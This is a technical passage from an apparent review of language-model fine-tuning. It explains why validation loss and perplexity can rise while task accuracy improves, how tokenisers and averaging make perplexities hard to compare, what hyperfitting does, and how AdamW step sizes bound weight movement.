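A tuned model becomes worse than the untuned one when its loss rises from its lowest point by more than it first fell. If the pretrained model already predicts the text well, tuning can lower the loss only a little, and a modest rise will cancel the gain. Text in an unfamiliar format allows a large early drop, so the loss can rise further before the tuned model is worse. In the GPT-2 runs, the early drop was about 0.43 nats.

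In one of the other runs, tuning did leave the model worse than untuned. When Shukla and colleagues trained parts of four layers for 25 epochs, training perplexity fell to 1.30 and test perplexity reached 204.86, about six times the untuned score. This looks like severe harm from memorisation, even with some four fifths of the weights frozen, but the scores may be wrong. Adding the fourth layer increased the trainable weights by only about 40%, yet training perplexity after 25 epochs dropped from 9.24 to 1.30. The paper also lists the same scores, to two decimal places, for a run with five layers. An error in the table or an unreported change of settings seems likely, so this run is weak evidence of how quickly tuning can make a model worse than untuned.

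Validation loss follows the same U-shaped curve in LoRA runs. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) trained adapters of three different ranks on 1,458 examples for up to ten epochs. The lowest validation loss, about 0.92, came at three epochs. Further training raised it by more than 46% while the training loss approached zero.

### More examples or more passes

In Feng and Yang's experiment with pairs of Quora questions, the gap between training and held-out loss shrinks with more training data. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 128, and the update counts below are calculated from that batch size.

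| Question pairs | Epochs | Updates (approx.) | Training loss | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,830 | 40 | 900 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 3,300 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 17,700 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

The validation losses in the table correspond to perplexities of 2.16, 1.50 and 1.32, compared with exactly 2 for a coin flip.

In the worked example, the model trained on 2,830 pairs had a worse average loss than a coin flip, despite being right nearly four times out of five, because it was confident in its mistakes. If the validation pairs it got right had as low an average loss as the training pairs, the pairs it got wrong must have averaged about 3.5. That loss corresponds to a 3% probability for the correct answer, so the model was typically about 97% sure when it was wrong.

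The table doesn't isolate the effect of data size, because the smallest dataset was also trained on for the most epochs. With fewer passes over the 2,830 pairs, the validation loss would probably have been lower. The total number of updates doesn't explain the overfitting, though, since the run that overfitted most made the fewest updates.

Feng and Yang also report a comparison that comes close to separating the two factors. They matched runs by training time, but two runs happen to have the same number of updates, about 4,400 each. Two passes over 283,000 pairs gave an accuracy of 86.8%, while 20 passes over 28,300 pairs gave about 83.9%, so accuracy was about three points higher with new examples than with repeated ones.

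This experiment has no zero-shot baseline. GPT-2 has no built-in way to output "same" or "different", so Feng and Yang added a new output layer, whose outputs are meaningless until it is trained. An untuned model with that layer would presumably perform at about chance. Compared with that presumed baseline, training for 40 epochs on the smallest dataset made the loss worse but the accuracy much better.

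### What happens after two epochs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied the number of epochs and kept the data fixed. They took 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks (support, leasing, security and docs) and trained for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. Each epoch count had its own run, in which the learning rate rose and then decayed over the full length of training, so the scores come from finished runs rather than snapshots of one long run. Such snapshots can look worse because the learning rate is still high. The main models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tuned both fully and with LoRA.

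For both models, both methods and all four tasks, validation loss reached its minimum by about epoch two and then rose through epoch eight. On the harder tasks it rose by 40% to 120%, although answer quality, as scored by an automated judge, did not fall as loss rose. These percentages are for loss, not perplexity. If the minimum loss were 0.40, for instance, a 120% rise would take loss to 0.88 and perplexity from 1.49 to 2.41.

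One check suggests that the learning-rate schedule did not cause the rise. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs at a constant rate, and the validation loss ended at 0.13, compared with 0.14 under the usual schedule.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, and its loss rose more sharply than that of the 8B models. They suggest that a small model exhausts what it can learn from the data sooner. The result comes from only one model, which is still much larger than GPT-2 or SmolLM2-135M, but it doesn't support the idea that small models are safe from overfitting because they have fewer weights to memorise with. It is also a reason for caution about the 20 to 25 epochs that Szep and colleagues consider for very small datasets.

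#### Whether the loss returns to the baseline

In the 8B models, the held-out loss did not rise back to the untuned level within eight epochs. On the harder tasks it ended at roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times its minimum, while the untuned models started at several times the minimum. The tuned models overfitted badly but still predicted the held-out answers better than the untuned models did. O'Neill and colleagues give no figure for the rise in the 1.7B model, so its loss may have come closer to the untuned level.

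The wide margin is probably due partly to the data. Each training answer was revised repeatedly until it met a particular customer's criteria, and an untuned model would have had no way to predict the resulting format. On text closer to the model's pretraining data, the same rise could push the tuned model's perplexity above the untuned model's.

O'Neill and colleagues say they include a run in their analysis only if its validation loss is below the untuned model's, which could bias their results by excluding the failures discussed here. In their largest experiment, however, all 288 full fine-tuning runs beat the untuned model, so the rule excluded none of them. That experiment trained nine models, the smallest with 0.6 billion weights, for one epoch on 5,000 examples. One pass over a few thousand examples therefore looks safe for held-out loss on the trained task, at model sizes not far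 above the threshold that Nair and Tao proposed, and the danger comes with repeated passes over the same data.

#### Fresh examples in place of repeated ones

When loss starts to rise after two epochs, a developer can stop there or collect more data and continue training. O'Neill and colleagues tested the second option with LoRA on the two 8B models, using 10,000 and 15,000 examples from three of the tasks. They did not test it with full fine-tuning or smaller models.

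One pass over 10,000 examples involves as much training as two passes over 5,000. In all 12 comparisons matched this way, the larger set gave a lower validation loss, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. The paper describes these 18 as matched too, but 1, 2 or 4 passes over 10,000 examples never involve the same amount of training as 1, 2 or 4 passes over 15,000. They probably compare runs with the same number of passes, in which case the larger set also had 50% more updates. The 12 comparisons are therefore better evidence that new examples help more than repeated ones.

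Even at the two larger data sizes, training for four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs, for every model and task. Two epochs over 15,000 examples gave the lowest loss in five of the six combinations of model and task.

The benefit of new examples depended much more on the task than on the size of the model. In one-epoch LoRA runs on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss by about 20% on the leasing task and about 8% on the security task, with little difference between the three sizes.

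### Why two perplexities may not be comparable

Published perplexities for untuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 vary widely. OpenAI reported about 29, Shukla and colleagues 34.5, and Tastan and colleagues 60.4. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) reported 54.5 in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*. All four groups used the same weights, so the differences must come from how they prepared and scored the text.

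Differences this large can reverse a conclusion. Shukla and colleagues' GPT-2 had a test perplexity of 34.5 before tuning and 32.4 after 35 epochs, measured under the same conditions. Comparing the 32.4 with OpenAI's 29 would wrongly suggest that tuning had harmed the model.

#### Tokenisers and bits per byte

Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A tokeniser that produces many small pieces creates many easy predictions, such as the end of a word whose beginning is already given. The text's total loss is then spread over more tokens, so perplexity falls. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar script into single bytes, and perplexity drops even though the model hasn't learned the language.

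Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total cost by the length of the text itself. *Byte Language Models* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{n}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $B$ is the number of bytes in the text, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits. As *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out, the number of bytes is a property of the raw text and is the same for every tokeniser.

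*zip2zip* (2025) uses an equivalent measure, byte-level perplexity, which is $\mathrm{PPL}^{1/\eta}$ for a tokeniser that averages $\eta$ bytes per token. A perplexity of 16 at four bytes per token and a perplexity of 4 at two bytes per token both give a byte-level perplexity of 2, or one bit per byte. Two models with these different perplexities can therefore predict the text equally well.

The ranking reverses in Arabov and Khaybullina's results for Bashkir, a Turkic language written in Cyrillic. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 medium and tuned the two larger models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

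| Tuned model | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.33 | 0.784 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.90 | 0.549 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.29 | 0.462 |

GPT-2 has the best perplexity but the worst bits per byte. The two columns together imply that its tokens average about 1.6 bytes, compared with about 3.7 for YandexGPT. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so many of GPT-2's tokens are only part of a letter, and the rest of a letter is easy to predict from its first byte.

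Even the second column is an imperfect comparison, because Arabov and Khaybullina cut each test document off at 128 tokens. GPT-2 uses 7.8 tokens per Bashkir word, so it was tested on about the first 16 words of each document, while YandexGPT was tested on roughly twice as much text. The models were therefore predicting different passages, but this probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 0.784 to 0.462.

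A subtler limitation of bits per byte is that it depends on the tokeniser even when the model has learned nothing. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates this with untrained models. If a model gives all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, its score on a text of $n$ tokens and $B$ bytes is $(n/B)\log_2 V$ bits per byte. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens but more bits for each, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each gave scores that differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

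Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that bits per byte is not neutral between tokenisers, contrary to a common claim. It remains a sound measure of how well a model and its tokeniser together predict a text, but it doesn't isolate what the model has learned. This problem doesn't affect a comparison of one model before and after tuning if the tokeniser stays the same, because loss and bits per byte are then exactly proportional.

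Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two don't rise in the same proportion. When Arabov and Khaybullina tuned the smallest standard GPT-2 on Bashkir, its perplexity on English text rose 76-fold, from 54 to 4,121, while its bits per byte roughly doubled, from 1.26 to 2.63. Both changes correspond to the same increase in loss, 4.3 nats per token. A percentage rise in perplexity therefore can't be compared directly with a percentage rise in loss, such as the 40% to 120% that O'Neill and colleagues found.

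#### Prompts, context and averaging

Whether the average includes the prompt matters most when prompts are long. In O'Neill and colleagues' support task, an example has about 5,500 input tokens and 167 answer tokens for the Qwen3 models. They average the loss over the answers alone. If they had included the prompts, the answers would have made up only 3% of the average. Doubling the answer loss from 0.1 to 0.2 would then have raised the average by 0.003 nats, so severe overfitting on the answers would have been almost invisible.

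The choice can also change which weights a researcher keeps. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fully fine-tuned some models on every token of a chat and others on the answer alone, for six epochs each. The researchers kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss over all tokens for the first group, and the epoch with the lowest loss on the answer letter for the second. These two rules can select different epochs even from the same run.

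Short windows raise perplexity. Shukla and colleagues scored GPT-2 on sequences of 512 tokens, while Arabov and Khaybullina used a limit of 128 in their language-modelling tests. This difference in length probably accounts for much of the gap between 34.5 and 54.5. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* reduces this effect of short windows with a sliding window, which moves forward in steps shorter than its own length so that later predictions still use some of the earlier text.

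Finally, researchers average over documents in two ways. They can pool all the tokens, compute one loss and take its exponential, or they can compute a perplexity for each document and average those. If two documents of equal length have losses of 1 and 3, pooling gives $e^2$, or 7.4, while the average of their perplexities, 2.7 and 20.1, is 11.4. For documents of equal length, the per-document average is never the lower of the two, and a few very difficult documents can dominate it. Arabov and Khaybullina computed both for Mistral-7B after extra pretraining on Bashkir text. The pooled perplexity rose by 1.15 and the per-document average by 1.46, so the same damage looked about a quarter larger with the per-document average.

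## When perplexity worsens but answers improve

Fine-tuning can raise a model's perplexity on held-out text while helping it answer more questions correctly, even if researchers measure the tuned and untuned versions the same way. One cause is overconfidence in wrong answers, as in Feng and Yang's GPT-2. Perplexity can also rise when the answers are right, because many questions have several good answers and perplexity depends on the probability of one reference text.

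### One reference solution among many

Suppose a problem is to find the cost of three boxes of four pens at 2 dollars a pen. A solution can start by counting 12 pens or by pricing a box at 8 dollars, and both give 24 dollars. If the untuned model gives each opening a probability of one half, its loss at that point is 0.69 nats whichever opening the reference solution uses. Now suppose the tuned model gives 0.99 to counting the pens and 0.01 to pricing a box. If the reference solution prices a box, the loss there is 4.6 nats, but accuracy doesn't change because it depends only on the final answer, and the model will still answer 24.

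Fine-tuning narrows a model's choices in this way because of how the loss treats alternatives, as Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, explain. A model computes a raw score $z_j$ for each token $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. If $y$ is the token that appears in the training text, the gradient of the loss at that position is

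$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for every other token. An update moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of $y$ and lowers all the others. A valid alternative goes down just as much as a mistake with the same probability. Repeated passes over the same solutions push the alternatives towards zero, and some of that narrowing carries over to new problems.

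Perplexity can also worsen while scores on multiple-choice tests improve. Many of these tests count an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a lower loss than the wrong ones, however high that loss is. Suppose the right option has a loss of 2.0 before tuning and the best wrong option has 1.9, so the model chooses the wrong one. If tuning raises these losses to 2.6 and 3.4, the perplexity of the right option rises from 7.4 to 13.5, but the model now chooses it. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this pattern in pretraining. A model with 1 billion weights made 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens, and the gap between right and wrong options kept widening after the validation loss had begun to rise.

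### Over-memorisation in Llama-3.1-8B

Ruan and colleagues call a stage of fine-tuning "over-memorisation" when test perplexity is high but test accuracy is still good. Most of their runs used LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning of a small model.

One run used 300 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for training and the rest for testing. Another used 10,000 coding examples for training and HumanEval for testing. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems scored by running the model's code.

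| Epoch | GPQA perplexity | GPQA accuracy | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 4.80 | 5.4% | 1.66 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 4.51 | 21.6% | 1.82 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 7.47 | 22.3% | 2.13 | 48.2% |
| 6 | 14.77 | 25.0% | 2.58 | 50.6% |
| 8 | 30.08 | 23.0% | 3.26 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 40.53 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 50.6% |

The tuned model's higher GPQA score seems to come from learning to give an answer. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The untuned model scored only 5.4%, which suggests that it often gave no answer that the scoring program could find. The tuned model scored about as well as guessing would, so its score isn't evidence that it knew any more science. The steady accuracy after epoch 2 also doesn't show that the ninefold rise in perplexity was harmless, because a model already at chance has little accuracy to lose.

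HumanEval provides better evidence because guessing almost never produces a working program. The untuned model solved 62 problems and the tuned one solved 83 after ten epochs, a difference of more than two standard errors. The tuned model's perplexity was worse than the untuned model's at every epoch in the table, so anyone judging these runs by perplexity alone would have concluded that tuning had only done harm.

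Open-ended answers followed a similar pattern. Ruan and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with a reference model's. Perplexity fell from 4.67 before tuning to 2.90 after one epoch, then climbed to 6.67 by the sixth. At the same three points, the win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 0.2%, 5.9% and 11.6%. At epoch ten, perplexity was 21.88 and the win rate was still 10.8%. Almost any tuning would have helped the untuned model, because it had no training in following instructions, but most of the improvement between the first and sixth epochs came while perplexity was rising.

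#### Full fine-tuning and smaller models

Ruan and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the 8B model on mathematics problems. Test perplexity began to rise at about epoch three, earlier than with the LoRA methods, and reached higher values. In a run on 10,000 problems at a learning rate of 0.000002, perplexity rose markedly between the first and tenth epochs, but accuracy on GSM8K did not fall. GSM8K was a favourable test because the training problems were variations on GSM8K and MATH problems.

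Ruan and colleagues then used LoRA on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and perplexity rose more in the larger models. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite when they compared a 1.7B model with 8B ones. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Ruan and colleagues used the same learning rates for every size but noted that larger models do best at lower rates, so a shared rate would have been relatively high for the 3B model. O'Neill and colleagues chose the rate separately for each model. Neither result settles how size affects overfitting below 1 billion weights.

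#### Costs that the main test misses

Ruan and colleagues compared two sets of weights from one LoRA run on 100,000 mathematics problems to find out whether a rise in perplexity is harmful. Perplexity on GSM8K was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10 as at epoch 3, but accuracy was slightly better.

| | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
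| Average accuracy on six other tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

The second row shows the average score on four versions of the test, each of which adds a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." These openings lowered the epoch-3 model's score by 1.5 points and the epoch-10 model's by 4.0. The epoch-10 model seems to depend more on the exact wording of its training prompt.

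The drop on the six other tests is harder to interpret. Almost half of it comes from MMLU-STEM, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Questions on that test have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing and probably reflect missing or unreadable answers. The average across the other five tests fell by only 1.2 points, and the score on one of them improved. Both models had also already been tuned, so these figures don't show whether either was worse than the untuned model.

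Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Ruan and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences. Most of the epoch-10 model's answers had confidence above 0.9, but the model was right only about three times out of four. This matters if a person or program uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

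The later model also gave more similar answers when asked the same question several times. When three or more answers were sampled and only one had to be correct, the epoch-3 model did better, despite its lower score on single answers. Variety also fell in full fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, a measure of distinct word sequences dropped from 48.7 to 35.5, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B had similar drops.

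### Hyperfitting

Severe overfitting can improve a model's writing. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of several models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was nearly zero. This took 20 epochs, or 5,000 updates in batches of eight, at a very low learning rate of 0.000001. The validation loss never fell below its starting point, so by that measure the models were worse than untuned throughout.

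The models then continued 300 passages from fiction, Wikipedia and BBC News, given the first 32 tokens of each. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and tends to make untuned models repeat themselves. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, wrote "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" over and over. Human readers compared each continuation with the original text. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the model's version or judged the two equally good.

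| Model | Perplexity on the opening | Short continuation (96 tokens) | Long continuation (224 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, greedy | 245 | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| TinyLlama, sampled | 245 | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| TinyLlama, hyperfitted, greedy | 467 | 44.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greedy | 36 | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sampled | 36 | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hyperfitted, greedy | 389 | 50.1% | 42.9% |

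Perplexity is high throughout partly because the openings are so short. Hyperfitting nearly doubled TinyLlama's perplexity, while its success rate on long continuations rose from 4.9% to 34.3%. But the untuned model reaches 21.1% if it samples at random from the more probable tokens, a common way to avoid loops, so much of the gain comes from fixing a problem with greedy decoding. The larger Llama-3.1-8B benefited less from hyperfitting, which was no better than sampling on short continuations and only slightly better on long ones.

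The hyperfitted models rarely copied their training passages. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training data. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked such copying, TinyLlama's success rate on long continuations was 35.0%, about the same as before.

#### Why sharper predictions raise perplexity

The hyperfitted models put most of their probability on a single token. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

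$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Suppose writers use two tokens equally often. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 predicts with an entropy of 0.69 nats and has a perplexity of 2. A model that always gives the first 0.99 and the second 0.01 predicts with an entropy of only 0.06 nats, but its average loss is 2.31 nats and its perplexity is about 10. If both tokens suit the sentence, the second model still writes good text.

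In one BBC passage, "press coverage of Manchester" is followed by "City". Untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. After hyperfitting, the probabilities were 92.8% and 2.0%, which raised the loss on "City" from 1.6 to 3.9 nats. Across all 300 original texts, the model's average entropy fell by more than half, the probability of its top choice rose from 48% to 74%, and its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103.

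The token a model ranks highest is partly arbitrary. When Carlsson and colleagues trained on the same passages in a different order, the resulting models' top-ranked tokens differed about 30% of the time. A reference text can match only one of these choices at each point, so two models may both write acceptable text and still have high perplexity on the reference.

#### Later tests

The ranking of the tokens must change for the writing to improve, because greedy decoding takes the top token whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.9. Sharpening alone would leave the text the same. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, measured this change in TinyLlama. They trained it on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs and again found less repetition but much higher validation perplexity. The hyperfitted model's top token differed from the untuned model's at 43% of steps.

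They also lowered the untuned model's temperature, which sharpens its probabilities without changing their order, until its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's. Distinct tokens then made up 39.7% of its text, compared with 68.4% for the hyperfitted model. Lowering the temperature could hardly have helped with greedy decoding, since it leaves the top token in place. In a more informative experiment, they added a fixed amount to the untuned model's scores for the 500 tokens that had risen most in the rankings. This only added noise, so hyperfitting must do more than make certain words more likely everywhere.

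Li and colleagues confirmed that the text becomes less repetitive, but the share of distinct tokens is a crude measure of quality because a list of random words would score very well. The evidence that people prefer the text comes from the original study.

#### What hyperfitting damages

Readers judged how well the text continued, not whether it was true. In one printed example, untuned Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave 1804 as the year the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified. The hyperfitted version gave 1805 and added invented details about the votes.

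Scores on knowledge tests also fell. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.4% to 58.9% with no examples in the prompt, and DeepSeek 7B fell from 46.4% to 44.5%. Carlsson and colleagues describe the effect on GLUE, a set of language tasks, as very small for most tests, but some of the changes were large. On SST-2, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, Llama's accuracy without examples fell from 84.7% to 39.3%. With a few examples in the prompt, the hyperfitted model scored 90.4%, so it could still do the task but no longer answered properly without examples. Hyperfitting is therefore more useful for writing fluent stories than for giving correct answers.

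### Lower perplexity with worse results

Perplexity can also improve while scores on other tests fall. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, tuned the chat version of TinyLlama on 3,000 Alpaca examples. In this federated setup, ten simulated clients each trained LoRA adapters on their own share of the data, and a server combined the adapters after every pass. After 15 passes, perplexity on 500 held-out Alpaca examples had fallen from 6.93 to between 3.80 and 3.90, but scores had dropped on all three other tests that Franklin considered informative.

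| Test | Untuned | Tuned (three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.6% | 55.2–56.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 27.4% | 24.6–25.2% |
| HellaSwag | 44.8% | 42.0% |

BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, had the largest drop, 6.4 to 7.4 points. But about 62% of its correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would match the untuned score. Franklin suggests that the untuned model tended to answer "yes" and that tuning weakened this tendency. If so, the drop doesn't mean the model became worse at reading. ARC-Easy's science questions mostly have four options, so the untuned model was close to chance there too. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, it was well above chance, but the drop was only 14 questions out of 500. All these scores come from one training seed.

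The results are weak evidence that tuning damaged TinyLlama, but they show that a model's perplexity on one kind of text can fall sharply without the model improving at anything else. Llama-3.2-3B's BoolQ score rose from 70.6% to about 74% after the same procedure.

#### Low loss and poor procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report a more troubling case, in which a model predicts the right kind of text well but still does the task badly. They drew a 14-step flowchart for booking a trip and had a larger model write 1,912 conversations that followed it. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on the conversations, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. A simulated customer held 200 conversations with each resulting model, and a language model rated how well each conversation followed the procedure, from 1 to 5.

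The lowest held-out loss was 0.81 for LoRA and 0.89 for full fine-tuning, compared with 2.22 for the untuned model. But the LoRA model scored lower on task success, at 2.54 against 4.11 for the fully tuned model. A second judge also scored the LoRA model lower, but by less (3.64 against 4.32). The LoRA model reached some kind of ending in 99% of its conversations, but often by skipping steps or failing to collect information that the booking needed.

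Dennis and colleagues conclude that LoRA learned the wording of the conversations but not the procedure. That is plausible because the loss averages over every word, and only a few words in a conversation determine which step comes next. Predicting polite phrases slightly better can lower the loss more than choosing the wrong step raises it.

Held-out loss may also hide the problem because researchers measure each prediction after a correct conversation so far, whereas in use the model continues from its own earlier replies. If it doesn't ask for a travel date when it should, every later turn starts from a conversation unlike those in the training data. Held-out loss doesn't measure the effect of such errors on later replies.

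The comparison may be flawed, though. Dennis and colleagues kept the fully tuned model's weights from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, but they say only that the LoRA runs lasted 20 epochs. LoRA's loss had already risen back to 0.86 by epoch six. If they scored the LoRA model at the end of training, its loss may have been higher than the fully tuned model's by then, and ordinary overfitting could explain some of its poor behaviour. They also tried only one learning rate for LoRA. Scoring the LoRA weights from epoch three would show whether low loss and bad behaviour occurred in the same model.

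### What each measure can be trusted for

Loss is most useful for comparing runs that differ in only a few settings. O'Neill and colleagues scored 224 tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the four business tasks, all trained for one epoch with various learning rates and batch sizes. They compared loss with judged quality using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when lower loss always goes with higher quality. Among runs with the same model, task and tuning method (LoRA or full fine-tuning), the correlation ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. It was weakest for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. On two of the tasks, loss did not help rank those runs by quality, probably because the eight runs on each task had very similar losses.

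Lower loss did not always mean higher judged quality when comparing model families or numbers of epochs. Among untuned models of similar size, Llama had a lower loss than Qwen on some tasks but also lower judged quality. With further training, judged quality held steady or improved through eight epochs even as validation loss rose. The judge applied the same criteria that O'Neill and colleagues had used to revise the training answers, so models trained for more epochs may have become better at satisfying those criteria specifically. These models became worse at following general instructions in about half the cases.

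Other studies have found the same thing over long training runs. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs, but success could keep improving much later, even on harder tasks than those in training. Success dropped sharply at some late checkpoints, so longer training was not reliably better. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a small BERT classifier had its lowest validation loss at epoch 4 and its best average classification score at epoch 11, although that score changed little after the early epochs.

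Loss is a much better guide to ability in pretraining than in fine-tuning. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against validation loss, across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data. A model can lower its loss a lot on a few thousand similar examples by learning one format or style of answer, but a pretraining corpus is too varied for that to help much.

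For very small models, accuracy is a noisy measure. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million weights. A difference of 0.05 in validation loss corresponded to only one or two points of average accuracy, and single benchmarks were too erratic to rank the methods. Many of the differences in Nair and Tao's results were about that size. In such cases, loss can reveal a change that a few hundred questions would miss, but only a task test can show whether the change matters.

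Choosing a checkpoint involves the same trade-off. In Ruan and colleagues' LoRA run, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2, but validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The epoch 9 model scored higher than the epoch 2 model on tests similar to the training data (53.0% against 51.7%) but lower on less similar tests (67.9% against 70.6%). With PiSSA, another adapter method, the later checkpoint scored three points higher on the similar tests and no lower on the others, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee better results on unfamiliar questions.

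They recommend setting a limit on validation perplexity and choosing the most accurate checkpoint below it, but they don't say where the limit should be. Setting it at the untuned model's perplexity would have ruled out every HumanEval checkpoint in their table, although all of them solved more problems than the untuned model. A developer who only needs correct answers can accept a higher perplexity if accuracy holds up on a large enough test that includes differently worded questions. If the model's probabilities matter, for instance in ranking texts or flagging doubtful answers, a perplexity above the untuned model's is a failure regardless of accuracy.

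## Learning rate and the number of updates

Training steps that are too large can be enough to make a tuned model worse than its baseline. Steps that are too small or too few do less harm, but they can leave the model no better than before. SmolLM2-135M's high training loss suggested too little training, and checking this requires estimating how far a given learning rate can move the weights.

### One AdamW update

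Most developers fine-tune language models with AdamW, an algorithm that scales the step separately for each weight. At update $t$ it takes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to one weight and refreshes two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, so their early values are too small. AdamW corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. It then moves the weight $\theta$:

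$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ applies weight decay, which pulls the weight very slightly towards zero and hardly matters in a short run.

At the first update, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute size, so the fraction is either +1 or −1. A weight with a gradient of 10 and a weight with a gradient of 0.001 both move by $\eta$. The fraction stays near 1 in size as long as the gradient keeps the same sign and size. If the sign flips at random from one batch to the next, the gradients averaged in $\hat m$ mostly cancel, and the typical step is about $0.23\,\eta$.

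So the larger gradients that Nair and Tao blamed for instability in full fine-tuning don't necessarily produce larger steps. Multiplying every gradient by ten would leave the updates almost unchanged.

### How far the weights can move

Nair and Tao's 10,000 examples in batches of 64 give about 156 updates per epoch. At a constant learning rate of 0.00002, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves about 156 × 0.00002 = 0.0031 in one epoch. Their rate declined along a cosine curve, which halves the average step and so cuts the distance to about 0.0016. If the gradient's sign is random, the moves mostly cancel and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so the weight ends up about 0.00015 from where it began.

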